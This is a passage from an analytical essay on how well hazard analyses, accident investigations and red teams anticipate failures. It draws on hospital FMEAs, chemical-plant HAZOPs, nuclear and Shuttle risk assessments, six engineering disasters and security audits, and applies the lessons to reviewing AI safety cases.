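Gilmore and Rowbottom give a practical example of the flaw. Their team gave "wrong patient called for treatment" the maximum severity of 10, but only 2 for probability and 2 for detectability. The product is 40, which put it 31st out of 36. Positioning a patient less than 5 mm off target scored 4 × 9 × 7 = 252 and came fourth. They propose writing the three scores side by side with severity first, so that grave failures stay at the top. This loses less information, but ranking failures this way has the opposite fault, because a failure of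 severity 10 that almost never happens comes ahead of one of severity 9 that happens every week.

Their figures also allow a rough check of the ranking against events. Five failure modes accounted for 18 of the 25 matching incidents, and none of the five was among the eight with the highest priority numbers. A centre that had worked only on those eight could therefore have prevented at most seven of the 38 incidents its staff went on to report. This does not prove the ranking wrong, because a priority number is supposed to reflect more than frequency.

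Incident records are more useful for adding failure modes to a hazard analysis than for correcting how it ranks them. Kornek and colleagues tested statistically whether reports of each failure mode were arriving faster than the experts' probability score implied. After ten months, they could correct one score, for the missing organ outline, from "several times a year" to "once a month". That failure mode eventually had 68 reports. No other failure mode had enough reports to change its score, and 12 of the original 23 had none. A failure mode without reports may be rare, or its safeguards may be working, or staff may not be reporting it.

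There is less evidence on whether acting on an FMEA prevents failures. *Implementation of an FMEA-guided quality-improvement workflow is associated with improved setup accuracy* reports adverse events in 2 of 65 lung patients whose treatment followed an FMEA-guided workflow, compared with 7 of 63 in a control group. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.093).

### Chemical plants

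Chemical companies have used hazard and operability studies (HAZOP) since the 1960s, and US regulators have required a formal hazard analysis for certain processes involving very hazardous chemicals since the early 1990s. Most of the evidence on what these analyses miss comes from accident investigators and the people who lead the analyses, and it doesn't show what share of incidents the analyses identified beforehand.

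Investigators report the same problems repeatedly. Kaszniak (2009), in *Oversights and Omissions in Process Hazard Analyses*, drew on investigations by the US Chemical Safety Board and concluded that companies were still misapplying the methods, leaving hazards "either undetected or unappreciated". An undetected hazard is missing from the analysis, while an unappreciated one is usually listed but ranked too low. Pasman and Rogers, in *HAZOP*, call scenario identification an Achilles heel of risk assessment and write that many accidents followed scenarios nobody had thought of in the analysis. They consider HAZOP especially weak on human error and organisational failures.

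Miller (2025), writing for the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), describes ten common oversights in hazard analyses. Teams often use a rule of thumb to dismiss a scenario as "double jeopardy" if it needs two independent failures at once, although catastrophic accidents have usually involved several failures within the same period. Some descriptions are too vague, such as "potential overpressurization", which doesn't distinguish a vessel at 1.3 times its maximum working pressure, which will probably hold, from one at 3.5 times, which will almost certainly burst. Companies also fail to carry out actions that their own analysis recommended. For severe scenarios, Miller recommends something close to a pre-mortem, in which teams assume that the bad outcome has happened and ask how they would detect and limit it, even when they can't name a cause.

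Practitioners reply that the problem is how companies use HAZOP. The Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy that has led thousands of these studies, says that a well-run one lists most accident scenarios and nearly all of the major ones. By this it means a study with a competent leader, expert team members, accurate diagrams and procedures, and separate analyses of start-up, shutdown and maintenance on running equipment. The consultancy says that 70 to 80 per cent of major accidents happen during such non-routine operations, and that more than 80 per cent of the HAZOPs it has audited do not cover them properly. It has also compared pairs of expert teams on the same unit, and found that each team missed about 5 per cent of the major scenarios the other had listed.

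This defence has some force, but it is hard to test. With so many conditions, one can nearly always explain a missed accident by pointing to a condition the company did not meet. The consultancy also sells the studies it is defending, and its own figures imply that HAZOP as companies ordinarily practise it has a poor hit rate. *Recipe for a Complete Process Hazard Analysis* (Tew and Bridges, 2017), written by staff of the same consultancy, estimates that most analyses address less than 10 per cent of the hazards in start-up, shutdown and online maintenance. Suppose that a typical analysis lists every hazard in routine operation and 10 per cent of the others, and that accidents are spread evenly over the non-routine hazards. If 70 per cent of major accidents are non-routine, the analysis will have listed 30 + 7 = 37 per cent of all major accidents. If 80 per cent are, the figure is 20 + 8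 = 28 per cent. These inputs are a consultancy's impressions, so the result is only a rough guide, but it is well below the hospital figures.

For an AI developer, the equivalent of start-up and maintenance might be training runs, internal tests and model updates. A safety case that analysed only ordinary customer conversations would leave the same kind of gap.

Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, argues that applying the older methods better would not be enough, because they assume that accidents happen when a component fails or when operating conditions deviate in a way that makes one fail. In plants that depend on software, the combination of components can be dangerous even when each does what its designers intended. Leveson's alternative, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts name the losses they want to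 prevent and draw the system, including its human operators and managers, as a set of control loops. They then identify commands that would be dangerous in some situation and look for reasons a controller might give one, such as a late or wrong sensor reading.

The best evidence for this argument is a comparison at a fertilizer plant by Jamal and colleagues, which Leveson describes. Before the plant began operating, an experienced team carried out a HAZOP of its carbon dioxide removal system and produced 436 actions. The team missed a requirement to cut off the seal gas supply when another unit, the methanator, tripped, and this omission later contributed to a hydrogen fire. A separate team that knew nothing about the fire then applied STPA, using only information from before the plant started. It identified the cause and the remedy with less than half as many people and in less than half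 the time.

The blind design is a strength. By contrast, Schmitz, Reniers and Swuste (2021) concluded in *Predicting major hazard accidents by monitoring their barrier systems* that their method could have predicted the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, but they already had the investigators' findings when they applied it. Still, the fertilizer comparison covers one incident at one plant, and Leveson, who developed STPA, is not a neutral judge of it. Also, if the researchers picked this plant because an incident there had escaped the HAZOP, HAZOP could not have done better than STPA. A fair test would also include incidents that a HAZOP had listed, to see how many of those an STPA team would miss. HAZOP's defenders could also reply that a trip is a kind of emergency shutdown, the sort of operation they say companies neglect.

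### Reactors and rockets

Nuclear and space engineers often go beyond listing and scoring hazards. In a probabilistic risk assessment, they estimate the probability of each accident sequence they can think of and add up the results. The total leaves out any sequence nobody thought of, so comparing it with later experience gives some idea of how much risk the analysts missed or underestimated.

*Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) compares predicted accident rates with actual ones to help NASA decide how large a safety margin to require. For nuclear power, it uses the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which estimated that a US reactor would suffer a core melt once in 20,000 years of operation. By the end of 2012, the world's commercial reactors had run for a total of about 15,000 years, with core melts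 at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is one in 5,000 years, or four times the predicted rate.

One analysis classifies only Fukushima as the result of a known risk. At Three Mile Island, the control room lacked adequate diagnostic equipment, which the 1975 study had not taken into account. At Chernobyl, operators made errors of a kind that analysts did not model at the time. Counting Fukushima alone gives one core melt in 15,000 years, which is close to the prediction. On this reading, the analysts estimated the risks they had listed fairly well, and most of the error came from risks they had left out.

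Three accidents are a small sample, however. At the predicted rate, the expected number of core melts in that time was 0.75, and the chance of three or more was about 4 per cent. The study was also about American reactors, and only one of the accidents happened in the United States. To get more data, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also analyses precursors, events that brought a reactor closer to core damage without causing it. It calls a precursor significant if it raised the chance of core damage to at least 1 in 1,000, and uses these analyses partly to check the accident sequences that risk assessments predict.

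The Space Shuttle allows a more detailed comparison. *Shuttle Risk Progression* used a late version of NASA's risk model, together with the experience of 30 years of flights, to work out what the risk had been at earlier points in the programme. The estimated chance of losing the crew on the first flight was 1 in 12. In 1982, the year after that flight, consultants had put the risk at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. (Another firm's estimate a year later, about 1 in 35, was much closer.)

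Benjamin and colleagues then removed from the model what NASA had learned from the losses of Challenger and Columbia, to estimate what a detailed assessment could have shown beforehand. Just before the 25th flight, on which Challenger broke up, the full risk was about five times the estimate from such an assessment. The 24 safe flights before it were weaker evidence of safety than they must have seemed, because even at a risk of 1 in 12 per flight, 24 successes in a row would happen about one time in eight.

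Benjamin and colleagues attribute both accidents to underappreciated risks. Engineers already knew that the seals on the booster rockets could fail in the cold and that foam from the external tank could damage the orbiter. Both hazards were listed, but NASA had ranked them too low. Benjamin and colleagues blame poorly validated models and overconfidence after earlier successes. Nobody had properly tested the foam damage model, for example, over the full range of flight conditions. The factor of five also comes from a model, so its direction is more reliable than its exact size.

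The Shuttle's risk could also go up without anyone intending it. After NASA followed a federal directive to stop using Freon to apply the foam, more debris hit the orbiter. The estimated risk of losing the crew rose by about 80 per cent, which made any earlier risk assessment out of date.

Unmanned rockets fail often enough to show how quickly engineers find what they missed. Across launch systems that first flew between 1957 and 1999, about 7 per cent of all launches failed. Among the first five launches of each system that had flown at least five times, 21 of 75 failed (28 per cent). Few of these programmes had a risk assessment to compare with, so the difference between the two rates measures how much engineers learned, and only indirectly how much they had failed to foresee. For the vehicles that Benjamin and colleagues examined more closely, the chance of failure halved after about 40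 flights, because engineers removed the cause of each failure once it appeared.

At first, the total risk of the Soviet Soyuz and Molniya rockets, which engineers developed under extreme time pressure, was about ten times the risk that Benjamin and colleagues attribute to known causes. The ratio was about three for the American Atlas and close to one for Delta. Delta's designers had started from an existing rocket, Thor, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. Thor had failed in five of its ten launches in its first year, so by the time Delta flew, its engineers had already seen most of the failures that might otherwise have surprised them.

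## Accident investigations: had the part that failed been named?

Accident investigators can help explain why a failure happened even though analysts had listed it, which a hit rate can't do, because they can question the analysts and read their files. Six accidents between 2003 and 2024 are documented well enough to compare what the analysts had listed with what broke.

### A hazard left open

The loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod is the most direct case, because the aircraft had a safety case completed only 18 months earlier. Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, and all 14 servicemen on board died. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, attributes the fire to leaking fuel that ignited on an exposed hot pipe. This pipe, the cross-feed duct, carried hot air from one engine to restart another in flight. According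 to the Society of Petroleum Engineers (SPE), it ran close to fuel piping through the bottom of a bay beside one of the tanks.

BAE Systems, the manufacturer, had given this danger its own entry in the safety case, Hazard H73. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the main criticisms from the official review of the accident, which Haddon-Cave led. BAE had left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified", and H73 was both. The work had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. The London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* quotes Haddon-Cave blaming a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

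BAE Systems had listed hazard H73 in the Nimrod safety case but had neither ranked it nor acted on it. H73 would count as a success in a hit rate for the safety case, but the entry was of little practical use because, with so many hazards still open, a reader had no reason to look at this one first.

The 30 safe years were also weaker evidence than they seemed. Haddon-Cave concluded that the fuel had probably overflowed during air-to-air refuelling. The RAF first equipped Nimrods for this in 1982 and came to rely on it much more in Iraq and Afghanistan, so a good part of the safety record came from flying with little or no air-to-air refuelling.

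### A risk that NASA had accepted

When the Space Shuttle Columbia took off on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off its external fuel tank and made a hole in the left wing. Hot gas entered through the hole during re-entry two weeks later, and the seven astronauts died. The investigators' report shows how NASA came to rank foam strikes too low, even though it knew they were a hazard.

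The foam came from the tank's left bipod ramp. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that this ramp had shed foam on seven flights, or about 10 per cent of those with usable pictures, although the design requirements forbade any shedding. After the third loss, in 1992, one NASA office recorded the damage in Hazard Report 37 as an "accepted risk", while another wrote that the foam was "not considered a flight or safety issue". In October 2002 a piece from the same ramp dented one of Atlantis's booster rockets. Managers asked for an explanation but let the deadline slip until after Columbia's flight. Nobody updated Hazard Report 37, and NASA had no process that required updating a hazard analysis after an anomaly.

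NASA's safety office estimated a 99 per cent chance that the ramps would not shed foam on the next flight, based on 61 earlier flights. The figure seems to come from counting one known loss across two ramps on those flights, or 1 in 122. But no one had ever seen the right-hand ramp lose foam. The count also began just after an earlier loss, and it treated flights without pictures as flights without losses. The Board found seven losses from the left ramp in 72 photographed flights, about 12 times the safety office's rate.

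Hazard Report 37 was also one of many documents. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, NASA's list of critical items tracked 5,396 hazards. Of these, 4,222 could destroy the orbiter and kill its crew, and NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of those because it could not redesign or replace the part. The heat shield was on the list. But since 2001 NASA had required its contractor to analyse hazards only within each subsystem, not across the whole Shuttle. Foam from the tank hitting the orbiter involves more than one subsystem.

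Outside analysts had made that connection much earlier. In a study for NASA in 1990, published as *Risk Management for the Tiles of the Space Shuttle* (1994), Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck divided the tiles on the orbiter's underside into zones. For each zone they estimated four probabilities:

- that a tile comes off, because of a debris hit or a poor bond;
- that its neighbours follow;
- that heat then burns through the skin;
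- that the burn-through destroys a critical system underneath.

They found that 15 per cent of the tiles accounted for about 85 per cent of the risk, and that some of the most critical tiles were not in the hottest areas. They advised NASA to inspect the bonds of those tiles and to reinforce the insulation on the tank and boosters. They calculated that such improvements could cut the risk of an accident from tile failure by about 70 per cent. Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001), in *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle*, put tile failure at about 10 per cent of the Shuttle's total risk, so following the advice could cut the total by roughly 7 per cent. They also pointed out, two years before the accident, that one NASA centre managed the tank and another managed the tiles.

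NASA acted on some of this advice. Paté-Cornell told Stanford Magazine (*Diagnosing the Shuttle Disaster*, 2003) that the Kennedy Space Center had run special tests on the most critical tiles, and that she had heard the Marshall centre had reinforced the foam. The Johnson centre decided that the study did not justify any changes.

The Board's investigation established that the foam had made a hole in the leading edge of the wing, which consists of reinforced carbon panels, and had not broken a tile. Before this was known, many news outlets had treated the study as a warning that had come true. Carnegie Mellon News' *Professor's Study Focused on Space Shuttle Tiles* (2003) noted that temperatures had first risen in the left wheel well, an area the study had called a critical risk. The study correctly identified where the debris would come from, but it was wrong about which part would break,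 or at least did not identify it. Preventing the foam from coming off the tank would have saved Columbia, while improving the tile bonds would not have.

The panels had been left out of the analysis because NASA assumed that neither debris nor ice would threaten them during launch. NASA's requirements for the leading edge stated that it need not withstand either, and the panels had to survive an impact of only 0.006 foot-pounds. The Board later estimated that the foam weighed about 1.67 pounds and hit at about 775 feet per second. That is an impact of about 15,600 foot-pounds, 2.6 million times the requirement.

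NASA had strengthened the leading edge against orbital debris and meteoroids. Engineers had tested the panels with projectiles of nylon, glass, ice, aluminium, steel and lead, and had added heat-resistant fabric behind them in case a small object in orbit made a hole. This was a reasonable priority, because debris and meteoroids were the largest single critical risk in NASA's risk allowances, at 1 in 200 per flight, according to a report by the US National Academies. Most engineers thought foam was too light to matter until the Board fired a piece of it at a panel and made a hole about 16 inches across.

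### Parts that the analysis left out

The I-35W bridge in Minneapolis fell into the Mississippi during the evening rush hour on 1 August 2007. The collapse killed 13 people and injured 145, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collapse of I-35W Highway Bridge* (2008). The bridge had been a worry for years, but mainly because of fatigue, the slow cracking of metal under repeated loads. Inspectors had found fatigue cracks in the approach spans. Minnesota then hired researchers at the University of Minnesota, and later the engineering firm URS, to study whether the main trusses might crack too.

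The first parts of the trusses to give way were gusset plates, the flat steel plates that join the beams, and the cause was not fatigue. The plates at eight of the bridge's 112 joints were only half as thick as they should have been, according to American City & County's *NTSB says design flaw contributed to Minneapolis bridge collapse*. The designers had made the mistake in the 1960s. Minnesota had since made the bridge heavier by thickening the road deck and adding a median barrier, and on the day of the collapse contractors had parked machinery, sand and gravel near the weakest joints.

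Engineers had several opportunities to find the error, but their standard checks did not cover it. ENR's *NTSB Cites Gussets and Loads in Collapse* reports that highway agencies generally left gusset plates out of load ratings (calculations of how much traffic a bridge can carry) and gave them too little attention in inspections. People assumed that the plates were stronger than the beams they joined. Comparing the bridge with its drawings would not have revealed the error, because the plates were undersized on the drawings too. The one visible sign was bowing in some of the plates, which appears in photographs from 1999 and 2003, but inspectors were looking for cracks and rust.

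The studies of the bridge were therefore serious but focused on the wrong part. Anyone who had asked the state's engineers in 2006 for the bridge's weak point would probably have got a well-informed answer about fatigue. Fatigue was a real risk, but the answer would not have revealed that nobody had checked the plates.

The failure of the spillways at Oroville Dam in California is a similar case with a longer written record. On 7 February 2017, water got through cracks and joints in the concrete chute of the main spillway and lifted part of it, and the flow then eroded the weak rock beneath. Operators cut the flow to limit the damage, and the lake rose until it ran over the emergency spillway for the first time. The hillside below eroded so fast that the authorities ordered about 188,000 people to leave. The dam held and nobody died.

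Experts had reviewed Oroville repeatedly before its chute failed. Between 2004 and 2014 the dam's owner, the California Department of Water Resources, held several sessions of potential failure modes analysis, a method similar to FMEA used in the dam industry. The federal regulator reviewed those sessions after the incident (FERC, 2018). The Independent Forensic Team (2018), a group of outside engineers, concluded that the failure of the chute, "although inevitable, was unexpected". The chute had cracked almost as soon as it was built. Staff first thought the cracks unusual, then decided they were normal and patched them repeatedly, which may have made things worse. Geologists had documented the poor rock before construction, yet every later review described it as good.

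The reviewers therefore failed more because they relied on earlier conclusions than because they lacked information. In an interim memo reported by KQED, the forensic team noted that nobody seemed to have compared the chute's original design with modern practice in almost 50 years. The team also criticised a habit of treating spillways as secondary to the dam. An analysis of how the reservoir might escape will give little weight to a failure that leaves the dam standing, even if that failure forces a whole city to evacuate.

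But people had named the danger at the emergency spillway. In 2005 environmental groups asked FERC to make the owner line the bare hillside below it with concrete, because they expected water to erode the hillside. A federal engineer replied the next year that the spillway met the guidelines and that some damage in a rare flood was acceptable. CalMatters' *Forensic report confirms Oroville Dam lapses* (2018) argues that an upgraded spillway would have handled the flows easily. During the crisis, the department's own engineers and geologists advised against letting the lake rise, but the managers were more worried about flooding the power station and overruled them.

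### A rating that depended on the pilots

Boeing had analysed MCAS, the software function that brought down two of its 737 MAX aircraft. MCAS pushes the nose down when a sensor indicates that the aircraft is pitching up too steeply. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, a sensor gave a false reading and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly until the crews lost control. The two crashes killed 346 people.

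In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance* (2019), the NTSB reports that Boeing's engineers had listed MCAS activating when it shouldn't as a hazard and rated it "major". In aviation that is the second of four grades, below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". A major failure may happen up to once in 100,000 flight hours, and a catastrophic one no more than once in a billion. Boeing chose "major" because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it. It tested this in a simulator by moving the tail surface as MCAS would, but without the false sensor reading that would have triggered MCAS, so its test pilots didn't face the shaking control column and conflicting warnings that the two crews did.

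Indonesian investigators concluded that if Boeing had rated the failure worse than major, it should not have let MCAS depend on a single sensor. The rating therefore shaped the design and explains the gap in the safety requirements that Bloomfield and Rushby point to.

Boeing also had some evidence against its assumption. A congressional committee reported in *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) that in 2012 one of the company's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS fault in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. In 2015 an engineer asked in an email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor.

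The second crash is harder to excuse than the first. By December 2018 the US aviation regulator had listed the failure and ranked it very high, estimating that without a fix it could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. While Boeing worked on a software change, the regulator left the aircraft in service and reminded pilots of the procedure for a runaway tail surface. This relied on the same assumption about pilots that had failed in the first crash.

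### A calculation that nobody ran

Early on 26 March 2024 the container ship Dali lost power on its way out of Baltimore and hit a pier of the Francis Scott Key Bridge, which collapsed. Six members of a road crew died. Engineers had been able to estimate this risk since 1991, when the association of US state highway officials (AASHTO) published a method in response to an earlier disaster in Florida, in which a ship hit the Sunshine Skyway Bridge and 35 people died. In its current form the method estimates how often per year ships will bring a bridge down:

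AF = N × PA × PG × PC × PF

where N is the number of ships that pass in a year, PA the chance that a ship goes off course, PG the chance that an off-course ship hits the bridge, PC the chance that the impact causes a collapse, and PF an adjustment for protective barriers. The engineer adds up the results over all types of ship and all exposed piers. For a critical bridge the total should stay below 1 in 10,000.

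The Maryland Transportation Authority, which owned the bridge, had never done the calculation. The highway officials had recommended it for existing bridges too, but the rules required it only for new ones, and the Key Bridge dated from 1977. The NTSB did the calculation after the collapse and reported in *Safeguarding Bridges from Vessel Strikes* (2025) that the risk was almost 30 times the threshold, or roughly 1 in 330 a year.

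That figure is more useful for ranking risks than for forecasting a collapse. A bridge with a risk of 1 in 330 a year will most likely still be standing in a century, so nobody could have used the 2010 figure to predict that the bridge would fall in 2024. But it would have justified better protection for the piers. The owner also didn't need to know why a ship might go off course to do the calculation. Investigators eventually traced the Dali's blackout to a loose wire, which a badly placed label had kept from seating properly in its terminal, and it is hard to imagine any hazard analysis of the bridge listing that label.

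### Sorting the six

| Accident | What people strengthened or watched | What failed | How earlier analysts had treated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nimrod XV230 | Nothing, for this hazard | Hot duct close to leaking fuel | Listed, not acted on |
| Columbia | Tile bonds; panels against orbital debris | Leading-edge panel, hit by foam | Foam strikes listed but ranked low; panel excluded by an assumption |
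| I-35W bridge | Fatigue cracks | Gusset plates | Excluded by scope |
| Oroville, main spillway | Cracks in the concrete, by patching | Chute and the rock under it | Excluded by an assumption |
| Oroville, emergency spillway | Nothing | Bare hillside | Listed by outsiders, not acted on |
| 737 MAX, first crash | Nothing, for a single sensor fault | Pilots' expected recovery from an MCAS fault | Listed but ranked low, because of an assumption |
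| 737 MAX, second crash | Pilots' instructions | The same | Listed and ranked high, not acted on in time |
| Key Bridge | Small barriers from the 1970s | Pier, hit by a large ship | No analysis done |

Several of these classifications are debatable. The I-35W bridge could go under "no analysis done", since the investigators found no sign that the designers had properly calculated the strength of the main plates. Columbia's category depends on whether one counts the failed part as the foam, which NASA had discussed for 20 years, or the panel, which it had declared out of danger. Whether a prediction looks right can depend on how broadly one describes the part.

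None of the six accidents belongs under "never considered". In the hospital studies, by contrast, teams had failed to list about a third or more of the incidents that staff reported. The difference probably has more to do with which accidents become famous than with how well engineers foresee them.

Wrong assumptions were more common in these accidents than hazards nobody had thought of. The beliefs that the rock was good, the foam harmless, the plates strong and the pilots quick each removed a part from the analysis or lowered its rank, and each had stood for years without a direct test. A list of hazards would not have helped a reviewer find these beliefs, because they determined what went on the list. I think the most useful lesson of the six for someone reviewing an AI safety case is that the statements of scope and the reasons for closing a doubt deserve at least as much attention as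 the doubts that are still open. In the AI assistant example, one such statement is the judgement that no outsider is likely to both want to remove the safeguards and be able to.

### What accident reports cannot show

An investigator who knows which part failed will read every earlier mention of it as a warning. The managers who read Hazard Report 37 in 2002 saw one accepted risk among thousands. NASA had granted 3,233 waivers for hazards that could destroy the orbiter, and the Shuttle had by then flown more than 100 times with one loss. A manager could have picked almost any of those hazards, predicted that it would not cause an accident on the next flight, and been right. The Board called severe debris damage to Atlantis in 1988 a "strong signal" of the threat, but acknowledged the hindsight by adding that this was "in retrospect".

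The National Academies' *Post-Incident Retrospective Process Assessment* suggests checking for hindsight bias by looking at safety analyses from similar facilities. If those analyses also missed the chain of events, the investigator should suspect that it seems obvious only now. If they anticipated it, there is a stronger case for criticizing the analysis that missed it.

This check gives mixed results for the four accidents where it is easiest to apply. Boeing does badly, because its KC-46 military tanker already had a version of MCAS that compared two sensors. At Oroville, the forensic team blamed general industry practice as well as the owner, which counts in the reviewers' favour. But water pressure under the slabs had already wrecked a spillway at Big Sandy Dam in Wyoming in 1983, and federal engineers had studied it. Minnesota's engineers were no worse than their peers, because highway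 agencies across the country had left gusset plates out of their load ratings. After the Key Bridge collapse, the NTSB found 68 other bridges whose owners had not assessed the risk from today's ships. The omission was common, but that hardly excuses it, because the method for assessing the risk had been in print for more than 30 years.

The check compares an analyst with the rest of the profession, so it can miss a bad habit that the whole profession shares. Even when it shows that a failure was hard for the people concerned to foresee, someone without that habit might have foreseen it.

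Selection is a more serious difficulty, because all six cases were included for having failed. In an industry with 100 dangerous weaknesses, analysts might list 90 and engineers might repair 80 of those in time, leaving ten listed and ten unlisted. If each remaining weakness is equally likely to cause an accident, half of all accidents will involve a listed one. In a second industry with 100 weaknesses, analysts might list only 50 and engineers might repair none. Half of its accidents would also involve a listed weakness. The two industries' accident reports would look alike, although the first had far better analysts and its engineers had prevented most of the accidents.

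For this reason, a proportion taken from the six cases, such as "five of the six had some kind of written warning", can't be used to estimate how often warnings are right. That would also require a record of the warnings that no accident followed. For Oroville, the record would have to cover every other objection that campaigners raised about Californian dams in 2005 and what became of each. As far as I know, nobody keeps such a record. The people involved in an inquiry also have reasons to look for a missed warning. Families want to know who was responsible, lawyers need a duty that someone neglected, and investigators have to recommend something.

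The cases can show that certain oversights are possible, and one good example is enough for that. A company can work on a safety case for nearly four years and still leave the fatal hazard open, and competent engineers can study a bridge for years without checking the plates that hold it together.

### Failures that perfect analysts would miss

In "737-Cabriolet" (2011), the sociologist John Downer argues that some accidents can't be blamed on poor analysis. These "epistemic accidents" happen because an engineering belief turns out to be false, even though there were good reasons to hold it beforehand.

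Downer's main example is Aloha Airlines flight 243, an ageing Boeing 737 that lost a large section of its cabin roof in flight in 1988. A flight attendant died, but the pilots landed the aircraft. Engineers had known the skin would crack with age. They believed a crack would grow slowly enough for inspectors to find it, and that if one did spread suddenly, the frame would confine the damage to a small flap that would let the air out safely. Instead, many tiny cracks beside a row of rivets joined up almost at once. Boeing had tested the design, but not on a fuselage with the same combination of age, salt air and failing glue.

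Downer argues that a test or model always differs from the real system in countless ways, so engineers have to judge which differences matter. They base that judgement on theory, which could be wrong. Further tests can check the theory, but those tests rest on further judgements about what is relevant, and at some point the engineers have to stop. Even if they reason perfectly from everything known at the time, some of their beliefs will be false, and occasionally one of these will cause an accident. Downer expects such accidents to be more common in new kinds of technology, where there is less experience to correct the theory, and to recur until someone learns the right lesson from them.

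One can test this on the six cases. If the investigators explained a failure using only methods and facts available before the accident, a perfect analyst could have predicted it.

By that standard, five of the six are clearly not epistemic accidents. The NTSB used ordinary strength calculations to show that the gusset plates were too thin, and a published formula to find the risk to the Key Bridge. The geology reports on Oroville were in the files. BAE Systems needed only to finish assessing a hazard it had already written down. Boeing could have run its simulator test with a false sensor reading.

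Columbia is the closest to what Downer has in mind. Experienced engineers believed that light foam could not break a hard panel, and more than 100 flights seemed to confirm this. They had also tested the panels against six materials they thought relevant, which is the kind of judgement he describes. Even so, the test that proved them wrong required no new science. Foam had hit the orbiter on most flights, and NASA could have fired some at a panel in any year of the programme. I would call it a failure to test a known threat, although I can see why someone who shared the engineers' beliefs would have spent the money elsewhere.

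This is weak evidence against Downer. He claims only that some accidents are of this kind, and six cases with many documented earlier warnings are the wrong place to look for them. He also points out that official inquiries tend to present epistemic accidents as ordinary ones. In the Aloha case, the NTSB put much of the blame on the airline's maintenance. Once a fault is known, an investigator can nearly always find some inspection that would have revealed it, and it is easy to say that somebody should have done that inspection.

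Conversely, a company could describe nearly every accident as unforeseeable, because almost any mistaken belief had some reason behind it. The question about methods and facts limits this excuse, but it doesn't account for the time and effort that testing takes. A perfect analyst with unlimited time would have tested foam, plates, rock and pilots, along with thousands of parts that turned out to be sound. A real team can run only a few such tests, and none of the six investigations had to say which ones it would have chosen without knowing the outcome.

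## Red teams: did they find the weakness that was later exploited?

Unlike accident investigators, a red team has to choose its tests before anyone knows what will fail. If it gets a dangerous answer past a filter, it has proved that the filter can fail, whereas an entry in a hazard list such as a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) is an opinion that something could fail.

The drawback is that a red team can spend weeks on a few lines of attack and learn very little about the others, whereas one of the London hospital groups listed 61 risks in two hours. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found similar gaps in the military's cybersecurity testing of weapon systems. HSToday reported that the military had not tested every programme and that its tests did not reflect the full range of threats.

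Attackers also adapt. When one way past a filter is closed, they move to the next, whereas repairing fatigue cracks in a bridge does not put more load on its gusset plates. Suppose a filter has three ways past it, which would take a determined novice 2, 5 and 40 hours. If a red team finds only the five-hour way and gets it closed, nothing changes for a novice who knows the two-hour way. If the red team gets both closed, the novice needs 40 hours.

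The hit rate is an awkward measure of a red team because it leaves out weaknesses that the system's owner repaired. If the owner repairs nothing, attackers may well use the weaknesses the team found, so a high hit rate is partly a sign of the owner's neglect.

### Audits and covert tests

The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which keeps records on federal employees, is an example of such neglect. The OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Federal Information Security Management Act Audit FY 2014* reported that OPM did not require multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) and that most of its systems had planned fixes more than 120 days overdue. According to CIO Dive, 11 of the 47 major systems were running without a valid authorisation. In 2015 OPM disclosed that intruders had stolen sensitive personal information about millions of people. Its director,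 Katherine Archuleta, told Congress that they had used a contractor's stolen login, a kind of attack that a second proof of identity makes harder.

The auditors had listed a relevant weakness and OPM had not acted on it in time. It is less clear that they had ranked it above the others, because the audit contained many serious findings. After the breach, OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit FY 2015* said that the auditors had been reporting critical weaknesses, and warning of a breach, for many years. A warning repeated every year will be right whenever a breach happens. US law requires a similar audit of every federal agency, so a fair test would compare the findings at agencies that had breaches with the findings at agencies that did not.

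Covert tests of airport security have found weaknesses, but there is no later attack to compare them with, so we can't tell whether a terrorist would have chosen the same ones. The Transportation Security Administration runs these tests on its own screening of passengers and baggage, and in 2015 it set up a process for dealing with the weaknesses it found. Defense Daily's *GAO Finds Mixed Results In TSA's Covert Testing Efforts* reports that the process had not resolved any of them when the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reviewed it.

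The overall result of a red-team exercise can also hide how well the defenders did. In August 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published the results of red-team attacks on two organisations that run critical infrastructure. The testers took full control of both networks, according to eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* (2026). But one organisation had stopped the first intrusion within minutes, and the testers continued only by assuming that an attacker had got in. The other received alerts and largely let the attack go on. This difference in response is the most useful finding, and it would be lost if both results were recorded only as "compromised".

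### Which software flaws attackers go on to use

Software security offers a much better test, because it has many thousands of predictions and a record of what attackers did. Vendors and researchers publish tens of thousands of flaws a year. NIST's *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2025) cites a study in which only 5 per cent of flaws had been seen in use by attackers. Security teams can't repair everything at once, so they rank the flaws, usually with one of two scores. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates how severe a flaw is, from 0 to 10. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) uses a statistical model to estimate the probability that attackers will use a flaw in the next 30 days.

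| Test | Rule for choosing flaws | Flaws chosen | Exploited flaws caught | False alarms among those chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical Security | CVSS of 7 or more | 50.7% | 74.6% | about 94% |
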